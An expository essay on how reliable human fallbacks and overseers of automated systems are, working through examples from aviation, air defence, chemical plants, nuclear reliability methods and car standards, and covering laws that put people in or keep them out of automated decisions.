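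Pilots can't stop an airliner in flight the way a worker can stop a factory robot. If they switch off the autopilot, they have to fly the plane themselves, and they need all the skills it was replacing, including those they practise least. Loss of skill is therefore much more dangerous in a cockpit than beside a factory robot.

The crew of an air-defence battery under attack can stop it from firing, but this may not be safe. Holding fire saves a friendly aircraft that the battery has mistaken for a missile. If the target really is a missile, though, it may kill the people the battery is there to protect. The same formula applies, with p as the probability that the target is friendly, H as the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft and F as the harm that a real missile would do. If the two harms are equal, the crew should hold fire only when they think the target is more likely to be friendly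 than hostile, so a serious doubt is not enough reason to stop, as it was for the factory worker.

Shutting down the whole battery is even worse, because it lets every other missile through. The crew could instead choose the targets by hand, but they would need enough time and recent practice. Sterz and colleagues list different ways to intervene, such as stopping a system, taking manual control and starting an emergency procedure that leads to a fail-safe mode. A battery's designers could also let the crew block fire on a single target while the battery continues to engage the others.

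The safe choice for the same machine can also change with the situation. When no enemy is in range, the crew can switch off a battery that behaves strangely and lose very little. During an attack, they may have to keep using equipment they no longer fully trust.

### Who has the last word

Sometimes a person has the necessary skill and controls but receives conflicting instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich, working two stations alone, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems issued coordinated instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both aircraft descended because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while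 the Boeing's crew followed the system. They collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller did not know what the collision-avoidance systems had instructed the crews to do. The Tupolev's crew had only seconds to choose between the conflicting instructions, and the rules of the time were not clear enough about which to follow. A Japan Airlines crew had made the same choice in January 2001 and narrowly missed another airliner. After Überlingen, international rules made clear that pilots should follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller contradicts it, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

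Giving the system priority makes sense because the two aircraft have to make opposite maneuvers. If one crew follows the system and the other follows a controller who cannot see its instructions, both aircraft may move in the same direction. The rule also means that pilots don't have to choose between the system and the controller, a decision they have no time to make well.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance makes the machine the fallback for the pilot. American F-16 fighters carry a system that continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls it upright, pulls it up and then returns control. This can save a pilot who has fainted in a hard turn and would not hear an alarm. The system waits until the last moment to avoid interfering with pilots who are flying low on purpose,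 and pilots can override it.

A machine used as the fallback doesn't get bored or need practice. But it can handle only the kinds of failure its designers anticipated, and it is dangerous if it acts on bad information. The software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor, moved the aircraft against the pilots' wishes.

In *Controlling Humans and Machines*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2016) discusses how machines could check people's use of weapons. He worries that people who insist on human control over weapons because they fear flawed robots may forget how flawed humans are. Gun locks and nuclear launch codes already restrict who can use a weapon, and software might one day prevent an attack on a hospital. With such software, a person would still have to decide to kill, but the machine could block the attack.

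People tend to resist machines that restrain them. Smith notes that cars generally have no speed limiters or alcohol locks, although these could make roads much safer. He also cites Jeffrey Lewis of the Monterey Institute for International Studies, who says the US Air Force generally resisted technical safeguards on nuclear weapons early in the Cold War because it feared they would make the weapons harder to use in a conflict.

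The resistance is sometimes reasonable, since a second veto also blocks some legitimate attacks. Suppose a soldier wrongly approves 5 per cent of unlawful targets and a machine wrongly approves 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, both will approve only 0.5 per cent of unlawful targets. But if the soldier also wrongly rejects 5 per cent of genuine threats and the machine 10 per cent, together they will block attacks on 14.5 per cent of genuine threats. Smith acknowledges that a machine that fails to recognise a threat could leave soldiers unable to defend themselves or others.

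It can also be hard to distinguish a machine that limits a person's attack from one that chooses its own targets. Smith's example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that flies over a wide area looking for enemy radars and dives into any it finds. One could say that a person attacks the whole area and the weapon spares everything except the radars, or that the weapon selects the radars itself.

Smith warns that a soldier who expects the weapon to spare civilians may also be more willing to fire. The soldier would then approve more unlawful targets, especially where the machine seems trustworthy. The two vetoes would no longer be independent, and the true rate of wrongful attacks could be well above 0.5 per cent.

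## Estimating how reliable the human fallback is

The soldier and the machine that both had to approve an attack would let through only 0.5 per cent of unlawful targets if their errors were independent. Engineers have to think about the same condition when they estimate how much safety a human fallback adds. Harm occurs only if the machine and the person both fail, and the chance of that is:

P(both fail) = P(machine fails) × P(person fails, given that the machine has failed)

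Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 runs. If the person supervising it misses one failure in ten, harm occurs once in 10,000 runs. But if that person relies on the same sensor as the machine, they may miss half of the failures, and harm would then occur once in 2,000 runs.

The second term is the person's error rate when the machine fails, which is easy to confuse with their usual error rate. A pilot who flies well on ordinary days may do much worse when the instruments disagree and a warning is sounding. The term also depends on the mix of failures. Suppose that 80 per cent of a machine's failures set off an alarm and the person misses 2 per cent of those, while the other 20 per cent are silent and the person misses 90 per cent of them. The person then misses 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 19.6 per cent, of all failures. Halving the misses after an alarm would lower this only to 18.8 per cent,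 while halving the misses of silent failures would lower it to 10.6 per cent. An employer who tests people only on failures with alarms could therefore record excellent results while most of the risk remains.

### The cost of stepping in needlessly

A human fallback can also override a machine that is working properly. Suppose the machine fails once in 1,000 runs on average, and the person catches 90 per cent of failures but wrongly overrides 1 per cent of good runs. Over 1,000 runs, the person prevents an average of 0.9 failures from causing harm and makes about ten wrong overrides. The fallback is therefore worth having only if a failure does more than about 11 times as much harm as a wrong override.

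More generally, let p be the probability that the machine fails, c the share of failures the person catches, and w the share of good runs the person wrongly overrides. The person reduces the total cost when:

cost of a failure ÷ cost of a wrong override > (1 − p)w ÷ (pc)

An employer can use this formula to decide whether to station a worker at the factory robot's stop button, although it leaves out her wages. The earlier formula was for deciding when she should press the button.

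A human fallback is harder to justify when the machine is more reliable. If the machine fails only once in 10,000 runs and the person performs as well as before, a failure must do 111 times as much harm as a wrong override for the fallback to be worthwhile. The person may also perform worse, because people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer.

Whether 111 is a high bar depends on the system. A needless stop on a production line may lose a few minutes of output, which is trivial compared with a crushed hand. But a driver who grabs the wheel while the car is correctly steering around an obstacle could cause the crash the car was avoiding. If wrong overrides are often that serious, a driver with these error rates does more harm than good.

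### Credit for an operator in a chemical plant

Chemical plants and refineries use layer-of-protection analysis, or LOPA. The analyst estimates how often something will start to go wrong, then multiplies that rate by the probability that each safeguard will fail when needed. Suppose a cooling pump fails once in ten years, the operator fails to respond properly to the alarm one time in ten, and the relief valve sticks one time in 100. The expected rate of accidents is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 a year, or one in 10,000 years. If the company considers that too frequent, it adds another safeguard.

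The operator's assumed failure probability of 0.1 is an industry convention called one credit. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for checking whether a particular alarm response justifies that credit. The tool estimates how long the operator needs to decide and act, and adjusts for working conditions. It can indicate that a response may justify more than one credit, but awarding two is beyond its scope.

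The credited failure probability of 0.1 covers the whole safeguard, including the equipment. If the sensor and alarm fail 2 per cent of the time, the operator 5 per cent and the valve the operator closes 3 per cent, the chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97, or 9.7 per cent. For the safeguard to meet the 0.1 figure, the operator can therefore fail only about half that often.

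A company also has to meet several conditions before it can claim the credit. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2026) requires a clear alarm, a practical action, enough time to carry it out, and an operator who isn't left in danger. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* adds the conditions that apply to any safeguard. The safeguard must be independent of the initial fault and of the other safeguards, able to stop the accident, and kept in working order. The company must also validate the claimed failure probability and periodically audit all of this. Because human error rates are hard to estimate and measure on site, some companies give people no credit.

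Independence is probably the hardest condition to meet. A presentation by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, HSE (2016), points out that operators both run the process and protect it. The operator's alarm may come from the control system's own sensor, or the operator may respond by closing a valve that another safeguard also uses. The Petro Solutions' trade-website article *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* accepts the figure of 0.1 only if the alarm shares no transmitter, network or other hardware with the initial fault.

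Process Improvement Institute (2026) gives an example from a plant that feeds liquid from storage spheres to a vaporiser, where danger arises if an operator doesn't switch spheres before the level in one gets too low. The analysts gave the ordinary level gauge and its alarm no credit as safeguards because they were part of the cause. A separate safety system had its own level transmitter and alarm, which left the operator more than 60 minutes to switch spheres. The analysts called the response to this alarm a "possible" safeguard if the operator acted quickly enough, and recommended describing the response in a troubleshooting guide.

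The second transmitter makes the hardware independent, but the same operator may have to respond to both alarms. Someone who missed the first because they had fallen asleep or left the control room could easily miss the second. An hour may be long enough for the operator to return or a colleague to notice, but the analysis would be stronger if the second alarm also sounded somewhere else.

### Credit for a driver

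Carmakers account for people's ability to prevent harm differently. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver or other road users could avoid the harm, which is called controllability. Together, the ratings determine how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the system, on a scale from A to D, where D is the strictest.

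The table shows the effect of controllability on a hazard that could kill someone in a common driving situation.

| Controllability class | Share of people who can usually avoid the harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% or more | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | D |

Class C0 also covers hazards that people can generally control. The boundary between C2 and C3 is the same one-in-ten failure rate that engineers at a chemical plant assume for its operator. They use that figure to calculate risk, whereas carmakers use the class to decide how carefully to build the electronics. Engineers who are too optimistic about drivers will therefore build less dependable electronics while also relying on drivers who are less reliable than they assumed. Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots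 would respond had a similar effect on the 737 MAX.

Testing these percentages takes many drivers. If the true success rate is r, the chance that all n drivers in a test cope is r^n. To rule out a success rate below 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a carmaker needs 29 drivers without a failure, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. Ruling out a rate below 99 per cent takes 299 drivers. If 20 drivers all cope, the test rules out only rates below about 86 per cent.

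The drivers in the test must also resemble those on the road. A result from people who are steering and watching traffic does not apply to a fallback-ready user who has been watching a film for half an hour.

### Credit for a nuclear control room

Nuclear engineers try to calculate a failure probability for each important action instead of assuming 0.1. This is human reliability analysis. One widely used method is SPAR-H, and guidance from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, divides it into five steps:

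1. Decide whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. The starting failure probability is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action.
2. Rate the conditions that affect performance. There are eight, including the available time, stress, training and the quality of the displays.
3. Multiply the starting probability by a factor for each condition.
4. Adjust for dependence on earlier errors.
5. Check the result against a minimum value, because a series of favourable ratings could otherwise produce an absurdly small probability.

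Suppose that the time is barely adequate, which multiplies the risk of a wrong diagnosis by ten, and that high stress doubles it. The probability rises from 0.01 to 0.2. If poor displays multiply it by another ten, the result is 2, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a different formula, where N is the starting probability and F is the product of all the factors:

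failure probability = NF ÷ (N(F − 1) + 1)

With N = 0.01 and F = 200, this gives 0.67, so a crew that would normally misdiagnose one fault in 100 would misdiagnose about two in three. Others can see the engineers' assumptions in the calculation and challenge them, but the answer still depends on an analyst's opinion of whether the displays are poor or merely average.

Analysts also compare the time available with the time required. Suppose a crew needs 20 minutes on average to restore cooling and has 30 minutes on average before the fuel overheats. Both times vary independently, following bell curves with a standard deviation of five minutes. The margin then averages ten minutes, with a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 minutes. The crew will run out of time in about 8 per cent of cases, even if it makes no mistakes. That alone would use up most of the one-in-ten failure rate allowed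 for an operator at a chemical plant.

### Adding a second reviewer

An employer may appoint a second person to catch failures that the first misses. If each misses one failure in ten and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in 100. But their errors may be correlated if the second reviewer uses the same screen, has the same training or assumes that the first has already looked carefully.

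The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for nuclear plants, has five equations for the probability that a human action fails when the human action before it has failed. They therefore suit a second reviewer better than a person who backs up a machine. Here k is the probability that the second person would fail if the two were independent. The last column assumes that k is 0.1, the machine fails once in 1,000 runs, and the first reviewer misses one failure in ten.

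| Dependence | Equation | Second reviewer's failure probability | Harms per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.1 | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.145 | 14.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.229 | 22.9 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.55 | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 |

With high dependence, the second reviewer prevents 45 of the 100 harms that would occur with one reviewer, half as many as an independent reviewer would. Better training may not help much, because even if it reduced k from 0.1 to 0.001, the second reviewer would still miss about half of what the first missed. Giving the second reviewer different information would be more useful.

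All five equations give the second person's failure probability as a + (1 − a)k, where a is the degree of dependence. On one reading, the second person is certain to fail in a share a of cases and fails at the usual rate, k, in the rest. For low, moderate and high dependence, a is 5 per cent, 14.3 per cent (one in seven) and 50 per cent.

Yang and Park (2026) report in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that those percentages have no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

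Yang and Park tried to estimate a from an experiment in which students raised the power of a simulated reactor. They used students because professional operators rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. If w participants failed the first action and m of them also failed the second, the formula is:

a = (m − wk) ÷ (w(1 − k))

The estimates of dependence for eight example pairs of actions ranged from 20 to 100 per cent. This suggests that low dependence may be too optimistic a choice for many pairs, but each estimate comes from only one or two people who failed both actions, and Yang and Park call their analysis preliminary. They also had to assume a value for k, and took 0.001 from SPAR-H. In one pair, about five students failed the first action and one of them also failed the second, which gives a dependence of 20 per cent. But if the second action was difficult and one student in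 five would have failed it anyway, the true dependence is zero.

They also looked for what made dependence stronger. Estimates of dependence were about 26 percentage points higher when both actions took place in the same area of the display, which fits the advice to give a second reviewer different information. Surprisingly, dependence was also higher when the two actions called for different kinds of thinking, perhaps because diagnosing a problem and then acting on it is effectively a single task. The six factors they tested explained only 37 per cent of the variation between estimates.

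Failure can also make people more careful. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, note that in probability theory an error can make later success more likely. A reviewer who learns that a colleague has just missed something may check more carefully. THERP's equations can't represent this because they never give a result below k.

Analysts using a newer NRC model examine how the first failure changes the situation for the next task. It may leave less time or make the task harder. In the cooling example, a first mistake that used up five minutes would raise the crew's chance of running out of time from 8 to 24 per cent. This approach takes more work than choosing one of five levels, but it shows the plant what to fix.

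Two reviewers who share responsibility can also make each other less effective. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they documented who did what in a hiring process with two formally appointed overseers, each of whom could reasonably have expected the other to catch a problem.

### Where the numbers come from

Engineers can study human fallbacks using simulators, drills, faults planted in working systems, and records of real operations, each of which has a different weakness.

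A simulator lets researchers repeat a dangerous failure safely and record what the person does. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, for example, tested airline pilots in a Boeing 737-800 simulator with failures that included the loss of hydraulic systems. But pilots who enter a simulator expect something to go wrong, so the results are better evidence of how they handle a failure than of whether they would notice one on an otherwise uneventful flight.

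Drills use the real workplace and the real team, so they can reveal a stiff valve or an unreadable label that nobody thought to put in a simulator. However, operators who know about a drill beforehand are unusually alert, and a plant can't create the actual hazard. The arithmetic for test drivers also applies here, so a plant needs 29 successful drills in a row to show a failure rate below one in ten. With four drills a year, that takes more than seven years, and half the operators may have left by then.

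Planting faults in a working system avoids much of the artificial alertness, because people don't know when one is coming. It is the best way to estimate how often they miss silent failures. However, engineers can plant only faults that they have thought of and can safely remove, which excludes many of the faults where a human fallback is most valuable. Planting faults too often also makes people more watchful.

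Records of real operations include surprises that no experimenter planned. MITRE, an American research organisation, selected 16,000 records of aircraft that stalled or came too close to another aircraft from five years of data on 30 million flights. It then measured how long pilots took to complete each part of the recovery. These times should be more realistic than simulator results, but a flight recorder can't show what the pilots were thinking or whether they had noticed the problem before they moved the controls.

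Flight records can also test assumptions about how people follow procedures. The NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of more than ten million flights into 32 American airports. Only 12.4 per cent fully kept to the height and route limits in the published arrival procedures. Many of the other crews may have had good reasons to deviate, such as avoiding a storm, but an analyst who assumes that crews follow the written procedure will often be wrong.

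Incident reports can't supply a failure rate. A review for the U.S. Department of Transportation used 20 voluntary incident reports and five accident reports, including those on Qantas flight 72 and both 737 MAX crashes, to study how crews respond to malfunctions. Such a sample can show why a crew became confused, but not how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar malfunctions went unreported.

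The FAA's *OUFPMS Report*, a 2013 review of how airline crews manage the flight path with automation, recommends using several dissimilar kinds of data. This is sensible, particularly if the results disagree. For example, a crew that always succeeds in drills but misses half the planted faults probably knows what to do but needs help noticing when to do it.

### What airline crews prevent

Pilots deal with malfunctions far more often than accident reports suggest. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, drawing on the FAA review, report that crews have to intervene because of a malfunction on 20 per cent of flights. Most of these recoveries are seamless.

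Holbrook and Null (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, compare this with the common claim that human error contributes to up to 80 per cent of aviation accidents. A NASA presentation, *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, reports that the world's commercial jets made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents from 2007 to 2016. If the percentages apply to all of these flights, crews managed malfunctions on about 49 million of them, and human error contributed to about 310 accidents. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), from the magazine of the airline pilots' union ALPA, concludes that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed.

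The comparison corrects an imbalance, but the ratio of 157,000 to one does not measure how reliable pilots are. The 20 per cent figure comes from observed flights and may not hold for every airline. The 310 accidents include some in which pilots made errors on aircraft that had not malfunctioned. More importantly, most malfunctions would not have caused an accident even if the crew had responded badly, and some would not have even if the crew had ignored them.

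The estimate depends heavily on how many malfunctions would have caused an accident without the crew. Suppose, for illustration, that in 100 of the accidents the crew failed to contain a malfunction. If all 49 million malfunctions would have caused accidents without the crew, pilots failed about once in 490,000 attempts. If only one in 10,000 was that dangerous, there were 4,900 such cases and pilots failed in about 2 per cent of them. If it was one in 100,000, they failed in about 20 per cent. The formula for joint failure requires the pilots' failure rate in these dangerous cases, but nobody has counted them. Kramer and colleagues acknowledge that there is little or no quantitative data on how many accidents crews avert.

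Accident records understate successful interventions because these leave no accident to investigate. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues compare the problem with the work of Abraham Wald, a statistician who studied bullet holes in Allied aircraft during the Second World War. Wald advised putting armour where the returning aircraft had no holes, because planes hit there hadn't come back. Accident investigators have the opposite problem, since they study flights that ended in accidents and rarely look at the millions that landed safely.

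Reporting systems make this worse because they are designed to capture errors. Observers on normal flights sort threats and mistakes into coded categories, but describe what a crew did well in free text, which is much harder to analyse. Pilots and controllers also told the NASA researchers that they saw little reason to report a good recovery, because they considered adapting to routine disturbances part of the job.

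The missing data matter when companies decide whether to keep people in a system. In 2016 Uber argued that pilot error was a leading cause of fatal accidents and that air taxi operators would therefore want full autonomy as quickly as possible. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues object that this ignores the accidents pilots prevent. They are right, but to show that pilots should stay, one would also need to know how many of the same malfunctions an automatic system could handle and what new failures it would introduce.

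At a fatal accident rate of one in ten million flights, the effect of a safety measure may take up to six years to appear in accident statistics. Airlines and manufacturers will have made thousands of other changes by then, any of which might explain the difference.

### Measuring whether oversight reduces harm

In March 2026, Gaube and colleagues published a definition of human oversight that they developed after a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. They define oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the system's risks, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. They judge the effectiveness of oversight by its results, specifically "the reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms" from the system.

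An evaluator who takes this literally has to compare the harm that occurs with the overseer against the harm that would occur without one. A catch rate isn't enough. Suppose a machine fails 1,000 times in a million runs and each failure does 100 units of harm, or 100,000 units in total. An overseer catches 90 per cent of the failures, but half of these catches come late, after 20 units of harm. The overseer also wrongly overrides 1 per cent of good runs, at a cost of one unit each. The remaining harm is:

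| Source of harm | Units |
|---|---|
| 100 missed failures × 100 | 10,000 |
| 450 late catches × 20 | 9,000 |
| 9,990 wrong overrides × 1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 28,990 |

This overseer reduces harm by 71 per cent, not 90 per cent. The same method would also count the benefit of an overseer who rarely prevents accidents but often makes them less severe, for example by braking before an unavoidable collision.

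The evaluator has to measure how often the system fails, how much harm each type of failure does if nobody intervenes, how many failures the overseer catches and how late, and how much harm needless interventions do. The harm without an overseer is usually the hardest to measure, because it would be unethical to let a dangerous system run unsupervised to find out. Evaluators can estimate it in a simulator. Where harm is minor and reversible, an organisation could randomly assign cases to run with or without oversight.

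Gaube and colleagues also list conditions that make oversight more likely to succeed, building partly on the four that Sterz and colleagues proposed. Checking these conditions takes less effort than measuring harm and helps explain why oversight fails, but a system could formally meet all of them and still have an overseer who intervenes too late. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) similarly warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

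It can also be hard to tell whose work reduced the harm. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct single outputs as they appear from those who watch for trends over days or weeks and have the system retrained. If a hospital's radiologists catch fewer AI errors this year than last, they may have become careless, or the developers may have fixed the model so it makes fewer errors. To tell which, an evaluator has to count the errors the radiologists missed as well as those they caught, for instance by having other specialists re-examine a random sample of scans.

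The definition does not specify how much mitigation is sufficient or what a human overseer should be compared with. An overseer who reduces harm by 71 per cent looks valuable compared with no overseer. But if an automatic stop at the same price would reduce harm by 85 per cent, the money would be better spent on the automatic stop.

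## How law and standards assign the role outside the military

Choosing between an overseer and an automatic stop is an example of function allocation, the engineers' term for deciding which tasks to give people and which to give machines. The best-known guide to it dates from 1951, when ten researchers led by the psychologist Paul Fitts published a report on air navigation and traffic control. It contained 11 statements about what each does better:

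| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint lights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
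| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Some of the Fitts list is out of date, since computers now store far more than anyone can remember, but engineers still cite it. De Winter and Dodou (2011) sought to explain this in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They judged the list by the criteria for a good scientific theory, such as plausibility and explanatory adequacy, and found that it met them.

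The list seems to suit people to the fallback role when a machine is failing, because it includes improvisation and judgment among human strengths. It doesn't include waiting, which takes up most of a fallback's time. The 1951 report urged caution about assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down.

Designers often don't compare the strengths of people and machines. They automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which was one of Bainbridge's complaints. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) think that even a careful comparison would fail. Automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so the strengths a designer listed may not apply to the new job. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how people and machines can work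 together, which means designing the two as a pair.

### The MABA-MABA trap

Lawmakers make a similar mistake, which Crootof and colleagues call the MABA-MABA trap. A legislator who worries that software is inflexible adds a person and expects the strengths of both. But the person and the software together form a new system with faults of its own. The person may slow the software down without improving its decisions, or the software may work too fast for the person to use any judgment.

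A person and a computer together can also do better than either alone. Jones describes an online chess tournament in 2005 in which two American amateurs, working with computers, beat a chess supercomputer and several teams of grandmasters. They were weaker players than the grandmasters but better at using their machines. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, attributed their success to a better process. Unlike a driver or pilot in an emergency, however, chess players have time to consult a computer before each move.

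The collision of the American destroyer USS John S. McCain shows how a sensible decision to use a backup can create danger. The ship's new navigation system kept making errors, so the captain often used its manual mode. He didn't know that this mode removed several safeguards and allowed the crew to transfer steering between stations without realising it. On 21 August 2017 they did so. A screen showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed. The ship changed direction unexpectedly, seemed impossible to steer and collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors.

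The McCain had a manual mode, so a law that only required one would not have prevented the accident. Someone also needed to check what that mode did when a worried crew used it.

### How law brings people in or keeps them out

Crootof and colleagues find that law affects whether people take part in automated decisions in four ways: by requiring, encouraging, discouraging or prohibiting it.

Some laws explicitly require a person to be involved. In Colorado, when a government agency uses facial recognition to make a decision with legal effects, a trained person with the authority to change the decision must review it. Other laws have the same result by accident. Only certain professionals may write prescriptions, so when software recommends a drug, one of them must still prescribe it.

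A law can also encourage organisations to involve a person by exempting those that do from other rules. In the United States, software that supports a doctor's decision can avoid regulation as a medical device if the doctor can review the basis for its advice. Duke University worked with officials to make sure that its system for warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, qualified. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation places extra duties on organisations that make significant decisions "solely" by machine, so they can avoid those duties by involving a person. Official guidance says that token involvement isn't enough, but the rule applies only to the final decision, and an earlier automated step may already have removed most of the options.

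Teachers in Texas successfully challenged an algorithm that evaluated their work, arguing that nobody would tell them how it reached its conclusions. A human decision-maker makes such a challenge harder, even if that person mostly follows the algorithm, so American governments have another reason to add one.

Where the law doesn't require human review, organizations tend to reduce it to save money and time. In the first three months of 2020, YouTube removed more than 6.1 million videos, and automatic flagging accounted for about 5.7 million of them. No law required a person to check each one. Human review can also add to the legal burden. The US National Security Agency reportedly limited human review of the communications it collected because it reasoned that a machine's analysis would not count as a search under the Constitution.

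Crootof and colleagues found no law that prohibits human involvement in an automated decision, though one scholar has proposed such a ban for cases where people would introduce error and bias. Legislators have come close by setting injured workers' compensation with fixed tables that allow no individual adjustments.

These incentives mostly depend on whether a person is present, and seldom on whether that person can do anything useful, so they are a poor way to obtain a human fallback. A company that adds a doctor to avoid regulation has no particular reason to give the doctor enough time.

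Laws that take people out of the loop can also backfire. Jones found five cases of laws backfiring, and three of them, on railway safety, warrantless searches and traffic enforcement, involved laws that had taken people out. The other two, on automated telephone calls and automated decisions in Europe, involved laws that had put people in. Five selected cases can't show how often either approach backfires, but they suggest that lawmakers won't solve the problem by always favouring people or always favouring machines.

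### Regulating the whole system

Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers state what role they want the person to have, consider the context, and regulate the system as a whole.

The stated role determines what the person needs. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains decisions only needs to understand them. Lawmakers who don't want to choose a role can require the company to declare one. A trucking firm would then have to say whether its driver is there to handle emergencies, to preserve a job or to take the blame. Few firms would admit to the last, so Crootof and colleagues suggest lighter supervision for firms that defend their answer well and penalties for those that are evasive.

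A person's freedom to overrule a system depends partly on their employer and the other laws that apply. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before prescribing opioids. Its maker says the risk score doesn't replace the doctor's judgment. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, so doctors have much less freedom to disagree than they formally appear to.

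Crootof and colleagues offer three American examples as models for regulating a whole system. The examples differ mainly in how much detail the regulator writes down.

Railway rules are the most detailed, and they cover systems including those that automatically stop a train to prevent an accident. Designers must keep the operator "in the loop" for at least 30 minutes at a time, give adequate warning before the operator has to act, and provide feedback on what the system is doing and why. They must put displays close to the controls they relate to, show urgent information in the centre of the operator's view, and use no more than seven colours. Companies must also record their assumptions about how people will perform, in a form that can later be compared with experience. A similar rule for aircraft might have exposed Boeing's assumptions about pilots sooner, at least after the first crash.

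Nuclear rules are shorter. Since the accident at Three Mile Island, certain applicants for permission to build a reactor have had to show that the control room reflects the latest knowledge of human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Separate guidelines, 563 pages long, cover the details of alarms, displays and workstations.

For some medical devices, such as machines that compress a patient's chest during cardiac arrest, manufacturers must test whether the intended users can operate them effectively. In its guidance, the regulator tells manufacturers to consider the lighting, noise and other equipment in the room. The guidance includes little about colours or screen layout, because the same device may be used in a quiet ward or a moving ambulance.

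Crootof and colleagues call these examples successful, but they describe what the rules require without measuring how many accidents the rules prevented. They acknowledge that such regulation is expensive and that expert agencies apply it in fields where failures can kill. It would be hard to extend to every program that sorts job applications, since it can run to 563 pages.

### Drivers, users-in-charge and supervisors

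Vehicle and aviation laws assign the fallback role more precisely than most. The table compares three road roles with that of airline pilots.

| Person | What triggers the duty | What support the law provides | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver of a highly automated car, Germany | A request from the car, or obvious signs that the system can no longer drive as intended | Enough warning, and controls that override the system at any time | When the driver is driving by hand again, with ordinary duties, or the journey is over |
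| Technical supervisor, Germany | A signal that the vehicle needs a decision, needs switching off or has stopped itself | Data about the situation, suggested manoeuvres, enough warning, and a vehicle that stops itself if the connection fails | When the vehicle goes out of service |
| User-in-charge, UK | A request from the car | A noticeable request, enough time to take control, and a car that copes if nobody responds | When the user takes control and becomes an ordinary driver, or the journey is over |
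| Airline pilots, EU | None, because they are responsible throughout the flight | A second pilot, training, regular checks and limits on working hours | When the aircraft has stopped and its engines are off |

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers take their attention off the road while a highly automated system drives. The person who switches the system on still counts as the driver and must stay alert enough to take over without delay. The Act doesn't set a minimum warning time, but UN Regulation 157 requires at least ten seconds in most cases for automated lane keeping.

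Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the car drives. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the car behaves. The user keeps a driver's other duties, such as having insurance. The government aims to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

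German and British law differ on what a person must do when the car fails to detect its own failure. Suppose the road ahead is flooded and the car drives towards the water without issuing a takeover request. In Germany, a driver who sees the flood, or to whom it should be obvious, must take over. In Britain, the user-in-charge has no such duty until the car issues a request. The German rule may prevent some accidents, but drivers must guess how attentive to be while the law allows them to look away. The British rule is clearer and gives the company a stronger reason to build a car that detects its own failures, but some users will do nothing when they could have helped.

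A user-in-charge who receives a request has a limited period to respond. The immunity ends when the user takes control or the period runs out, even if the user has done nothing. The law requires the period to be long enough for the user to prepare, so its length depends on what regulators mean by "prepared". In the German insurers' simulator experiment, heavily distracted people took 12 to 15 seconds to look at the mirror and the speedometer. If the period were ten seconds, many users would become legally responsible for driving before they knew what was behind them.

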